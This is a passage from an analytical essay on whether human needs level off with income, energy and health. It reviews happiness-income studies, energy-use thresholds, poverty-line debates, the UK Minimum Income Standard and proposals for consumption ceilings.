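| $40,000 | 30 | 32.5 | 30 |
| $80,000 | 30 | 36.3 | 40 |
| $160,000 | 30 | 38.1 | 50 |
| $320,000 | 30 | 39.1 | 60 |

Only the plateau has a level above which more income brings no benefit. On the curve with a limit, each doubling of income halves the remaining distance to 40, so someone has to choose how close to 40 is enough, as with the minopt. The logarithm has no limit, so a threshold can't be set this way.

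On a chart with a logarithmic income scale, a logarithmic relationship between income and well-being appears as a straight line, while a plateau appears as a line that bends and then runs flat. To distinguish them, a study needs many people with incomes far above the suspected bend, and a measure of well-being on which high earners can still score higher. Researchers should estimate where the bend is instead of assuming its location. They also need to separate the effect of income from the effects of other differences between rich and poor people. If they find no statistically significant gain above the bend, they should report how large a gain their data could have missed.

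### Health: a flat curve between countries and a slope within them

In 1975 the American demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their national income per head. The Preston curve rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. Part of this flattening comes from plotting income on a linear scale, because the curve is much straighter on a logarithmic one.

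Preston also found that the whole curve had moved upwards between the 1930s and the 1960s, so life expectancy at a given national income was higher than before. He attributed between 75% and 90% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy to factors other than countries' current incomes. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) that women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by about three months a year since 1840, from 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. A planner who had treated the Swedish figure as the optimum would have set it about 40 years too low.

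At any given time, extra national income improves health less in richer countries, but people's health has not reached an upper limit. A flat curve among rich countries also does not prove that their residents would gain nothing from more provision. The United States is richer than Spain and Americans die several years younger on average, but the two countries also differ in diet, violence and access to doctors.

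Within rich countries, health keeps improving with social position well above poverty. The Whitehall study followed about 17,500 male civil servants in London from the late 1960s. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot and his colleagues found that, over ten years, men in the lowest grade died at roughly three times the rate of men in the highest. Executives and professionals just below the top also died at a higher rate than the men above them, even though they had secure jobs, decent pay and free health care, and would have counted as having enough on most lists of needs.

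Raj Chetty and colleagues (2016) found a similar slope in American tax and death records. Life expectancy rose with income throughout the distribution, and the gap between the richest and poorest 1% was 14.6 years for men and 10.1 for women. We would not expect the rise to continue among the rich if health levelled off at an ordinary middle-class income.

The link between income and lifespan does not show that giving comfortable people more money would make them live longer, because illness also reduces earnings and a good education can improve both health and income. David Cesarini and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by studying Swedish lottery players, since chance decides who wins. They found no evidence that wealth affected adults' mortality. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran in the United States from 1974 to 1982, researchers randomly assigned families to free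 care or to plans that charged them part of the cost. People with free care used more of it, but on most measures the average participant was no healthier, although poorer people with high blood pressure did benefit.

These experiments suggest that, for most adults in a rich country, extra money and extra ordinary medical care have small effects on health. They do not explain the difference between Marmot's executives and the men above them. Marmot's later research on civil servants linked heart disease to having little control over one's work. If that is the cause, the executives lacked some autonomy that more medical care would not have given them.

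### Energy: sixty gigajoules, and what stops there

The best-known evidence that needs are satiable comes from research on energy. In *Socio-economic conditions for satisfying human needs at low energy use*, Vogel, Steinberger and colleagues (2021) compared 106 countries with about 90% of the world's population, mostly using figures for 2012. They measured energy in gigajoules (GJ) per person per year, where one gigajoule is about 278 kilowatt-hours. Following Doyal and Gough's theory, they chose six measures of need satisfaction and set a threshold for each:

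| Need | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Healthy life expectancy | 65 years |
| Food | People who get enough dietary energy | 95% |
| Water | People with an improved source | 95% |
| Sanitation | People with improved facilities | 95% |
| Education | Education index | 75 |
| Minimum income | Absence of shortfall below $3.20 a day | 95% |

All six measures rise steeply with energy use in poor countries and hardly at all in rich ones. On the international trend, a country reaches every threshold at 60 GJ per person. Above that level, doubling energy use goes with an improvement of less than 5%, or 10% for education. Vogel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that needs are satiable.

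Their method makes some levelling off inevitable. For each need they chose an upper limit, S, and related the logarithm of the distance from S to the logarithm of energy use, E. This amounts to fitting

need satisfaction = S − A × E^(−c)

where A and c are positive numbers that the data determine. Each doubling of energy then removes the same fraction of the remaining gap, as in the middle column of the first table (where c = 1). They chose this form because it suited the data best, which is some evidence for it. But if a measure cannot rise above 100%, a curve with a limit will nearly always suit it better than one without.

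Most of the six measures have such a limit. Once everyone has an improved water source, the water score stays at 100% even if the pipes later stop leaking and the water tastes better. The minimum income measure goes further, because it ignores all income above $3.20 a day. It is a capped objective of the kind the first section described, so its plateau follows from its definition and is not evidence that people stop benefiting from more income.

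Healthy life expectancy is the most informative of the six because it has no fixed maximum. A gain of "less than 5%" may still be valuable here, since 5% of 65 years is more than three years of healthy life.

The 60 GJ figure also depends on the thresholds. It is the energy use at which the trend lines have crossed all six, so requiring 98% access to sanitation would raise it. Only 70% of the countries above 60 GJ reach every threshold, and the share is 75% at 80 GJ. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), Robert Jackson and colleagues compared 140 countries on nine measures and found that most of the measures levelled off between 10 and 75 GJ. They counted primary energy, which includes losses in power stations, so their range is not directly comparable with the 60 GJ figure.

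Energy use is also a poor guide to what people receive. Countries that use a lot of energy tend to have better public services, and Vogel and colleagues found that ignoring such factors generally overstates how much need satisfaction depends on energy. Their figures also leave out the energy other countries used to make imported goods, so a rich country that buys its steel and clothes abroad appears to need less energy than it does.

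Other researchers add up the energy required for a fixed bundle of goods. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020) estimated that everyone could have a decent living standard in 2050 with 13 to 18 GJ per person, given efficient technology and a very equal distribution. Jarmo Kikstra and colleagues (2021) put the worldwide requirement after 2040 at 156 billion GJ a year, which is about 17 GJ each for nine billion people. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan (2024) calculated that 30% of the world's current resource and energy use could provide decent living standards for 8.5 billion people.

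These calculations are useful for climate policy, but they cannot test satiability, because the researchers decide how much floor space and hot water is enough and then work out how much energy that takes. Their totals are so far below 60 GJ mainly because they assume a well-organised world, while the 60 GJ figure reflects what countries were doing in 2012. So even if a need has a fixed threshold, the energy required to reach it can fall by more than two-thirds.

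### Income and happiness: the plateau at $75,000

Happiness surveys come closer to measuring welfare as a whole, at least if welfare is a matter of how life feels. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey of Americans. Gallup had asked people whether they felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day, and whether they smiled a lot. Average scores rose with the logarithm of household income up to about $75,000 and then levelled off, but people's overall ratings of their lives kept rising above that income.

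The famous $75,000 figure was less exact than it sounds. It was the midpoint of a survey category that ran from $60,000 to $90,000, as Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers explain in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023).

For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments of the day. They gave more than 1.7 million reports on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He found no plateau. Each unit of log income went with an increase in well-being of 0.109 standard deviations up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it, so a doubling of income went with an increase of about 0.08 standard deviations in both ranges.

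Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions. Someone who already answers yes to every question about pleasant feelings cannot score higher if her life improves. In the two earlier studies that found a plateau, over 70% of responses from even the poorest group were at the maximum for positive feelings, compared with only 5.5% of responses in his own data.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each doubling of income raises average happiness by 0.5, happiness at any income follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people say yes when their happiness is above zero.

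| Income | Average happiness | Share who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.5 | 69% |
| $40,000 | 1.0 | 84% |
| $80,000 | 1.5 | 93% |
| $160,000 | 2.0 | 98% |
| $320,000 | 2.5 | 99% |

In this example, happiness rises by the same amount each time income doubles, but the share of people who say yes rises by 15 points at the first doubling and by less than 2 at the last. A researcher who saw only the answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that money stops mattering at $80,000.

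### The joint reanalysis and its critics

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the problem together, with psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They suspected that the Gallup questions could detect unhappiness but could not distinguish contented people from very happy ones. If so, the plateau might be real only for unhappy people. They ranked the people in each income group of the smartphone study by happiness and measured how much happiness at each part of the ranking rose with income. The next table gives some of their results in points on a 100-point scale for each doubling of income, assuming natural logarithms.

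| Position in the happiness ranking | Gain per doubling up to $100,000 | Gain per doubling above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% from the bottom | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 15% from the bottom | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 25% from the bottom | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 35% from the bottom | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Among the least happy people, the gains almost disappear above $100,000. They continue at about the same rate for people in the middle and seem to get larger among the happiest 30%.

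Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that a high income may not relieve the miseries that remain for the least happy, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. If they are right, these people still do not have enough, because their lives go badly and more income no longer provides what they lack. An official who set the threshold where the benefits of income run out would count the unhappiest people in the sample as having no shortfall.

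The evidence for this plateau is also weaker than it looks in the table. For the people 15% from the bottom, the statistical uncertainty allows anything from a loss of 0.2 points per doubling of income to a gain of 0.7, about half the rate below $100,000. And the study compared unhappy people on $50,000 with different unhappy people on $200,000, rather than following the same people as their incomes changed.

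In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (2024), Arslan objects that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. They split the data there and fitted a separate line to each side, which allowed predicted happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, a curve that flattened did not predict happiness clearly better than a straight line. If there was any flattening, it came after $200,000, where there are few observations.

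In *Income and emotional well-being* (2024), the economist Mikkel Bennedsen kept the two separate lines but looked for the income at which they fitted best. He reports a break between $175,000 and $250,000, with a flat line above it for both happy and unhappy people. This would restore the plateau at more than twice the old figure. But his model still allows a jump at the break, which Arslan also criticised in the joint paper, and only three income groups, containing about 9% of the sample, lie above it. Bennedsen says that more research is needed before drawing a definite conclusion.

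Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the same 33,391 people: a plateau at $100,000 for the unhappy, a plateau at about $200,000 for everyone, and no clear plateau. The sample includes too few rich people for researchers to tell which conclusion is right.

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans with two wealthy samples of 49 and 2,129 people. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy groups close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that the millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than even people earning more than $500,000 a year.

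The comparison between wealthy people and those on $70,000 to $80,000 is probably the best evidence against an early plateau in life satisfaction, though it has obvious weaknesses. The data on the wealthy came from earlier studies that did not measure how they felt from moment to moment. The gap in satisfaction is also suspiciously large. Knowledge at Wharton reports that it is nearly three times the gap between people on $70,000 to $80,000 and the poor. If "poor" means $15,000 a year, a logarithmic curve would give a gap that large only at an income of about $9 million. Some of the very rich earn that much, but most millionaires do not. Either money raises satisfaction more at high incomes than a logarithmic curve implies, or the wealthy differ in other ways that make them more satisfied.

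### How much of this does money cause?

The association between income and happiness is small. In the smartphone study, the correlation between happiness and log income is only 0.09, and the typical person on $250,000 is about five points happier on a 100-point scale than the typical person on $15,000. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache. A bend in a line this shallow is very hard to see, and small differences between the kinds of people at each income could create or hide one.

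*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites studies of American time-use diaries, with a replication in Germany, that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. These studies also weaken the case for a plateau, because happiness has to rise with income before it can level off.

Lotteries again provide a better test of causation. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, but the effects on happiness were much smaller. *The increasing cost of happiness* mentions a similar result, in which a major financial gain improved people's judgments of their lives without changing their mood much. Money therefore probably causes some of the rise in life satisfaction. Its effect on daily feelings is less certain at every income, including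 those below the supposed plateau.

In Killingsworth's 2021 data, higher incomes above $80,000 went with more of all five pleasant feelings he measured, but with less of only four of the seven unpleasant ones. Fear, anger and stress did not clearly decline further. This fits the idea that money relieves suffering up to a point and then mostly adds enjoyment, which needs theorists could accept because they do not claim that enjoyment has a limit. But people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and well-being. A sense of control is close to what Doyal and Gough mean by autonomy, one of their two basic needs. If it keeps growing with income, that need may have no plateau within the range of ordinary incomes.

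### Rising standards

Even if people's reports of their wellbeing do level off, their lives may still be improving. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that people in rich countries had not become happier as their countries grew richer. Gough uses this finding against advocates of unlimited growth, but warns that people adjust their expectations to what they have.

One explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Suppose a person's score is W = a + b × ln(x/m), where x is their income and m is the average income in their country. If one woman's income doubles, her score rises by b × ln(2). If everyone's income doubles, x/m stays the same and nobody's score changes. Scores in a single year's survey would then rise with the logarithm of income, without a plateau, even if surveys repeated over fifty years of such growth showed no gain.

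Some evidence supports this. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties and found that both absolute and relative income reduced negative emotions, but only relative income increased positive ones. *Inequality and Social Rank* reports that a given rise in income increases life satisfaction more in more equal countries. A theory based on rank predicts this, because a small rise moves someone past more of her neighbours when incomes are close together.

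People's lives may also improve while their standards rise. A woman who gets central heating may soon regard a warm house as normal and give her life the same 7 out of 10 as before. On an objective list account of welfare, she is better off because she is warmer, but her rating does not reflect this. A hedonist would say that if she feels no better, the heating has stopped improving her life. Survey answers alone cannot settle whether she is better off, because she would give the same 7 on either view.

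Comparisons between countries produce equally mixed results. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) tested several definitions of basic needs on several data sets and found no income level above which well-being stopped rising with income, either between countries or within them. *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* (Proto and Rustichini, 2013) used a method that assumes no particular shape for the relationship and removes some of the fixed differences between countries. It found that life satisfaction flattens above a national income of about $15,000 per head.

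*Subjective well-being, happiness and income* finds that life satisfaction within countries plateaus at incomes of €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany, €45,000 in the United Kingdom, €60,000 in Australia and €80,000 in the United States, though it levels off only partially in the last two. People's physical needs differ too little between France and the United States to explain this gap. If the plateaus are real, they must depend on prices, public services and what people are used to, and they would probably move as those things changed.

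### Which needs level off, and where?

The case for satiation is strongest where the body can use only a limited amount of something. A person can eat enough calories, drink enough clean water and recover fully from an infection. We know this from physiology and don't need national income data to show it. Even in these cases, often only the narrow need is satisfied. A household with clean tap water, for example, can still gain from better plumbing.

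Health as a whole does not show a plateau. Extra income and ordinary medical care add little to health in rich countries, but life expectancy keeps rising as knowledge improves, and the best-off civil servants lived longer than colleagues who were already well off. Education is harder to judge because the index used for it has a maximum score. There is little direct evidence on autonomy, though Killingsworth's findings about control suggest that its benefits do not plateau. On present evidence, overall life satisfaction rises with income in a way that fits a logarithm better than a plateau, though nobody can say with confidence what happens above about $200,000.

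In most areas, then, the data show a range where further gains are small, but not a threshold. The width of that range depends on what counts as small. In the middle of the joint study's happiness ranking, each unit of log income went with about 1.2 points out of 100, so an extra $1,000 at income x adds roughly 1,200/x points, if the link is causal. On this logarithmic curve, halving the smallest gain that counts doubles the threshold. An official who ignores gains below 0.01 points per $1,000 will stop raising incomes at $120,000, while one who ignores only gains below 0.005 points will stop at $240,000. With a cutoff of 0.001 points, the threshold is $1.2 million, far beyond most of the data.

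## Who sets the threshold, and by what standard?

The data mostly show where gains become small, so someone still has to decide how much is enough. Adam Smith thought custom settles part of the question. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he counted as necessaries both what people need to stay alive and what respectable people, even of the lowest rank, cannot decently go without by local custom. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in most of Europe in Smith's day a labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

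If Smith was right, a clothing threshold that suited ancient Athens would have been too low for eighteenth-century Glasgow. The British sociologist Peter Townsend and the economist Amartya Sen accepted this, but in the 1980s they disagreed about whether any part of what counts as enough is the same in every society.

### Sen and Townsend

The dispute grew out of surveys of York that applied one fixed standard and found that the share of working-class people in poverty had fallen from 31% in 1936 to under 3% in 1951 (Sen 1983, *Poor, Relatively Speaking*). Townsend thought such standards were much too low. He set a threshold 40% above the basic rate of state assistance, plus rent, and found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960. He later defined poverty as lacking the diets, amenities and activities customary in one's society. He suggested that, without a better criterion, the threshold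 should rise and fall with average real income.

Sen welcomed the attack on complacency but objected to a purely relative threshold. Widespread hunger in the Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45 obviously made poverty worse, even if the gap between rich and poor did not change. And someone who can buy only one Cadillac a day is not poor just because his neighbours can buy two. Sen also rejected using the level of state benefits as the threshold, because a government could then reduce measured poverty by cutting benefits.

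His own answer is that poverty is absolute in capabilities but often relative in commodities. Smith's labourer needs to be free of shame, not just less ashamed than other people, and in his society that takes a linen shirt. A British child may need a television to follow her schoolwork when a Tanzanian child does not, though both have the same need for education. Where most families own cars, the buses may be so poor that a family without a car is worse off than it would be in a poorer country.

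For Sen, the level of capability that counts as enough can stay fixed while the threshold for resources, meaning what a person needs to reach that level, varies between societies. This threshold also varies between people in the same society, since a disabled person may need more money than her neighbour to get around the same town.

Townsend was not persuaded. *Necessities Laid Bare* (Dunn, 2021) quotes his reply that society is "manufacturing" needs while it decides who gets the resources to meet them. Yamamori regards the quarrel as largely a misunderstanding between two disciplines, and points out that Townsend and Sen both traced their views to Smith. Some of Townsend's followers, for instance, thought Sen was proposing a harsher threshold, but he was not, since a life without shame can be expensive.

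In Sen's answer, the goods a person requires to avoid shame depend on custom, but so do what counts as shameful and which activities make up the life of the community. C is therefore less independent of s than the formula suggests. Someone also has to choose the community. Peacock argues that Sen's approach therefore allows for an "affluent poor", such as a banker who feels ashamed among his friends because he has no second home. Smith's reference to the lowest rank would exclude the banker. Dunn notes that Smith also left tea, sugar and ale out of the necessities, since a labourer could go without them and keep his self-respect.

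### Procedures for choosing

Five procedures are in use, and they give the decision to different people.

| Procedure | Who decides | What moves the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of median income | Officials, who choose the percentage | The median income |
| Public survey of necessities | A majority of respondents, item by item | Public opinion |
| Expert reference budget | Mainly specialists | Evidence and prices |
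| Decent living standards | Researchers, who apply one list worldwide | Revisions to the list |
| Minimum Income Standard | Small groups of residents, with expert checks | Reasons that the groups accept, and prices |

A threshold set at a share of median income, commonly 60%, is the easiest to calculate and the least connected to need. Suppose the median is £30,000, so the threshold is £18,000, and a woman has an income of £17,000. In a recession the median falls to £22,500 and her income to £15,000. The threshold is now £13,500, so she no longer counts as poor, although she has lost £2,000. By this measure, Bulgaria has also had a lower poverty rate than Britain, though poor people in Britain had noticeably higher living standards.

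Mack and Lansley (1985), in *Poor Britain*, put the question to the public instead. Respondents sorted a list of items into necessities and merely desirable things, and an item counted as a necessity if a majority said it was one. Someone who lacked necessities because she could not afford them counted as poor. This method respects people's judgment, but respondents have little reason to examine their views, since nobody asks them to defend an answer or tells them what it would cost.

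Budgets set by experts avoid that problem for matters such as nutrition, but experts are less help in deciding how often a pensioner should be able to see her friends. Researchers have drawn up reference budgets for many European Union member states, with experts leading the work and members of the public contributing.

Researchers who study decent living standards worldwide have no international forum to consult, so they start from universal needs and specify default amounts. The list used for some of the energy estimates in the previous section includes 50 litres of clean water a day, a home at about 20°C and access to a computer. A common list makes countries comparable, but it covers only the material side of need and leaves out most of what Smith meant by shame.

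### How the Minimum Income Standard works

Since 2008, researchers in Britain have asked small groups of residents to set the threshold by discussion. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) describes the method and its latest results. The groups work from a definition, drawn from earlier discussions with the public, in which a minimum covers food, clothes and shelter as well as the opportunities and choices people need to take part in society.

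1. **Researchers recruit groups**, typically of six to eight people with different incomes and backgrounds but the same kind of household. Pensioners discuss pensioners and parents discuss families.
2. **The group considers an imaginary person.** Members do not talk about their own needs. They picture walking around this person's home and list what each room should contain, then consider life outside it.
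3. **They specify each item**, including its quality, how long it should last and where to buy it.
4. **Experts check parts of the list.** A nutritionist turns the suggested meals into a healthy weekly menu, for example, and later groups review her changes.
5. **Further groups of new people revise the list and settle disagreements.** The researchers then price everything.

More than 160 groups have taken part. *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2024* (Davis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2024) presented the most recent budgets that groups built from scratch. Thirteen new groups reviewed those budgets for 2026. An item stayed unless a group gave a clear reason for changing it and reached agreement.

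The results are modest but cover far more than survival. They include broadband, a smart television and a week's holiday in the UK for every household, and inexpensive smartphones for adults. Families with children get one second-hand car, and working-age adults without children get bus passes. Food is mostly supermarket own-brand, though not the very cheapest. The next table gives weekly costs in towns and cities outside London, rounded to the nearest pound.

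| | Single adult | Pensioner couple | Lone parent, two children | Couple, two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | £80 | £133 | £152 | £211 |
| Social and cultural participation | £64 | £88 | £146 | £180 |
| Rent | £137 | £161 | £184 | £184 |
| Childcare | £0 | £0 | £272 | £265 |
| Everything else | £203 | £231 | £384 | £469 |
| Total | £483 | £613 | £1,138 | £1,310 |
| Gross annual income required | £31,500 | £33,400 | £67,600 | £77,400 |

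A single adult working full-time on the minimum wage reaches only 73% of the standard after housing costs. According to The Highland Times' *25 Million Across UK Living Below Minimum Income Standard, Report Finds*, a record 25 million people live below it, including more than half of all children. The researchers say that someone below it is unlikely to have an acceptable standard of living, though they do not call it a poverty line. They add that people with extra needs, such as those from a disability, may lack an acceptable standard of living even above it.

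Some of the changes since 2008 reflect new technology. Groups have treated home internet access as essential for every household since 2014. But most respondents in the latest British survey that Dunn reviews did not call it a necessity, so people may give a different answer when they discuss an item than when they vote on it.

The biggest recent change concerns housing. In 2008, groups thought a home rented from a council or housing association was adequate for everyone. By 2014, groups of working-age adults without children decided that private renting was more realistic for them, and in 2026 pensioners and parents agreed. They still considered social housing good enough but did not believe a household could get it in time. One father in Cardiff, whose son is disabled, reported an estimated wait of at least eight years.

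Private renting is much more expensive. According to Big Issue, a couple with two children had to earn £69,400 to reach the standard in 2024. The 2026 figure is £8,000 higher, and the change of tenure accounts for £3,800 of that. In the formula, T rose because s got worse while C stayed the same; nobody had decided that families should live better. A government could lower this threshold by building houses. Similarly, groups added £200 a year per adult for health care because of long waits in the public health service.

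### When people expect too little

A procedure that relies on what people say they need may set the threshold too low if they have learned to expect little. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such adaptive preferences to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, provides an example from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although Indian widows were often severely deprived. If the widows had come to regard poor health as normal, a panel of widows might have set a very low threshold for medical care.

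Townsend thought that the British public had a limited idea of need and borrowed the Marxist term "false consciousness" to describe it. Researchers on a later British survey suggested that respondents had named fewer necessities because hard times had lowered their expectations. Dunn doubts this, pointing to growth in real median incomes. But even if incomes had fallen, the shorter list would not have proved that expectations had dropped, because people might have thought harder about what they could do without. To distinguish between these explanations, we need evidence of what happens to people who go without the items.

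The Minimum Income Standard offers some protection against low expectations. A woman who has stopped hoping for a dry bedroom may still say that an imaginary woman should have one, and others in her group may never have lived with damp. The nutritionist can correct a poor diet that the whole group regards as normal. These safeguards don't help if the whole society expects too little in an area where no expert checks the list.

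The 2026 housing decision also shows how a budget can fall short even when no one's preferences have adapted. Participants wanted secure tenancies, and a pensioner in Bristol worried about getting a letter telling him to leave. They accepted private renting because they had to specify something a household could get. The money threshold rose even though it now buys less security, although a law that came into force in May 2026 has since ended evictions without a stated reason. Groups also complained at length that they could not find public dentists, but kept a budget that assumes people use them. One participant put the private price of a root canal at £800.

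This suggests recording the standard and its price separately when an objective is written down in advance. Recording the standard as "a warm, secure home" makes it possible to see when security is missing, which "£184 a week for rent" would not show.

### When people expect more and more

The opposite worry is that the threshold will rise as fast as provision, so that people never have enough for long. Townsend's view comes close to implying this, and Dunn traces it to the nineteenth-century German writer Wilhelm Schulz, whom Marx quoted. Schulz imagined a country where output per head grows by a third in ten years while a worker's pay stays the same. He concluded that the worker has become poorer by a third. (Dunn suspects he meant a quarter, since the worker's pay has fallen from 100% of its original ratio to output to 75%.)

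The important question is how fast the threshold rises compared with average income. Suppose

T = k × mᵉ

where m is average real income, k is a constant, and e is the percentage by which the threshold rises when average income rises by 1%. Let the threshold be £20,000 at first, and consider a man with £16,000, or 80% of it. Everyone's income then doubles, including his.

| Value of e | New threshold | His income as a share of it |
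|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed threshold) | £20,000 | 160% |
| 0.5 | £28,300 | 113% |
| 1 (purely relative threshold) | £40,000 | 80% |

If e is 1, growth that everyone shares will never bring him up to the threshold. He can reach it only if the gap between him and others narrows. If e is 0.5, shared growth brings him up to the threshold once average income has risen by about 56%.

The surveys suggest that e is between 0 and 1. Dunn finds that in Britain the value of the things people call necessities has risen more slowly than incomes. Majorities in Benin, Gabon, Liberia and Mali called electricity, a radio and a television necessities, although average income in these countries was far lower than in Britain. If needs were proportional to national income, their lists should have differed much more from Britain's.

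Budgets do not always rise in real terms either. Excluding rent, the minimum budget for a single adult rose by 2.3% in the year to April 2026, while prices rose by 2.8%. The budget fell behind prices even though the groups had put a streaming service back on the list. One woman in Norwich said she had felt left out because she had never seen *Stranger Things*. It is hard to say whether the subscription is a new way to meet the old need for company or a higher standard, but it costs only £5.99 a month.

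So the objection is partly right. If e is above zero and incomes grow without limit, the threshold also grows without limit. A society that satisfies the objective this year can have new shortfalls in ten years. But it only has to keep up with the threshold and can use any gains beyond it for other purposes, which a maximiser can never do.

The designers of an objective have to choose both a threshold and a rule for revising it, because what people need changes. A budget written in 2008 and adjusted only for prices, for example, would by now leave some people without the internet access that job applications and schoolwork often require. Revisions should depend on what has changed. A new requirement for taking part in society is a good reason to raise the threshold, and a stronger one than a survey showing that people would like more.

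### A threshold that not everyone can have

A standard may suit the people who set it but be impossible to extend to everyone else. Angela Druckman and Tim Jackson (2010) calculated the 37% cut in British emissions mentioned in the section on needs theory. With everyone living on the Minimum Income Standard, emissions would still be 7.3 tonnes a head. Gough compares this kind of figure with worldwide limits for holding warming to 1.5°C, which are 2.5 tonnes a head by 2030 and 0.7 tonnes by 2050. The British minimum would be almost three times the first limit and ten times the second. The calculation is old, and Britain has since stopped burning coal for electricity, so the current figure is probably lower, but the fall would have to be large to meet either limit.

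Gough points out that the British groups' lists of necessities are based on existing roads, houses and shops, and he does not conclude that people should give up what is on them. A family needs a car because life in its town is difficult without one. With better buses, the same family could take its children to football with far lower emissions, so here too the capability can stay fixed while the society changes what people need to achieve it.

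But rebuilding a country takes decades, and in the meantime emissions above the limit harm other people. This is why Gough wants a maximum as well as a minimum. In the work on "consumption corridors" that he draws on, the minimum lets everyone live a good life and the maximum leaves enough for others, including future generations. Over time, a society would reduce its total material consumption and redistribute the rest so that everyone reached the minimum.

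The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has argued for a ceiling on different grounds. Her view, limitarianism, holds that in the world as it is, nobody should have more than a certain amount of valuable goods, particularly income and wealth. She argues that great wealth buys political power, which undermines democracy, and that the money could meet urgent needs, including extreme poverty and climate change. She does not claim that being rich is bad in itself.

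One way to locate such a ceiling starts from the floor. The Brazilian sociologist Marcelo Medeiros proposed finding the income C* at which everything above it would exactly pay for lifting everyone up to the floor:

sum of max(xᵢ − C*, 0) = sum of max(T − xᵢ, 0)

Suppose five people have incomes of 8, 12, 20, 40 and 70, and the floor is 15. The shortfalls are 7 and 3, which add up to 10, so the ceiling, C*, is 60. The richest person gives up 10 and nobody else pays. A British estimate that Gough cites, using the Minimum Income Standard as the floor, puts the ceiling at about £150,000 a year. It assumes that all income above the ceiling is taxed away and that people would keep earning as before, which they surely would not. Gough accepts that this method cannot find an ecologically sustainable maximum, because it balances money and does not account for emissions.

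Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, argues that sufficientarians who think that distribution above the floor doesn't matter can consistently accept a ceiling. They have usually made that claim about a world in which everyone already has enough, whereas Robeyns's limit is for a world in which some people do not. He adds that sufficientarians say a lot about what people are owed but little about who owes it, and that a ceiling identifies some of the people who should pay.

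Hickey also argues, more tentatively, that when resources are scarce, any minimum entitlement implies a maximum. If ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2, nobody may take more than 12, because the other nine must have 18 between them. In general, if n people share R units and each is entitled to T, the limit is R − (n − 1) × T. The argument is sound, but the limit is quite weak. If the same ten people shared 300 units, one person could take 282 of them. The limit also applies to resources and not to welfare, since someone could get more welfare from her 12 units without harming anyone.

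If a welfare objective covers everyone affected, including future people, it already gives a reason to limit any consumption that pushes some of them below the threshold. A separate ceiling on consumption is most useful when the objective covers only one country or one generation and would otherwise ignore harm to everyone else.

Floors and ceilings can also conflict. If a decent life in Britain takes 7.3 tonnes of emissions a head and the ceiling is 2.5, there is no corridor between them. Britain would have to exceed the ceiling for a time, leave some residents below the floor, or find a way to meet the same needs with fewer emissions. The constrained optimum described earlier would lower the target for everyone, but people below the original floor would be just as deprived.

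### Would an outsider accept it?

Doyal and Gough propose a "dual strategy" for choosing satisfiers, which combines the codified knowledge of experts with the experience of the people whose needs are in question. The two sides should be willing to compromise about satisfiers, but not about the general character of basic needs. For instance, a village meeting can decide how to organise its school, but not that girls don't need education. Gough wants the discussion to be as informed, participatory and free of vested interests as possible. He thinks neither the Minimum Income Standard nor the European budgets achieve this, because the former relies too much on citizens and the latter too much on experts.

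He would like to extend the approach by telling citizens about the emissions from the things they discuss. France tried something similar with its Citizens' Convention on Climate, which reported in 2020. Over nine months, 150 randomly selected people agreed on 149 proposals, including limits on heating and air conditioning. People who know how their choices affect others may choose a different minimum, but those others still don't take part in the discussion.

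A good procedure gives the people who took part a reason to accept its result, but an outsider needs to see the reasons for each item. She can ask whether going without it harms people's health or keeps them out of work, education or friendships, and whether something cheaper would do as well. She can answer these questions without sharing British customs. She could agree that a teenager in Leeds needs a laptop for homework, just as Sen's British child needed a television, but she might doubt that a family needs the seaside holiday. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation cites research in which holidays improved families' well-being, but this does not show that families suffer serious harm without them.

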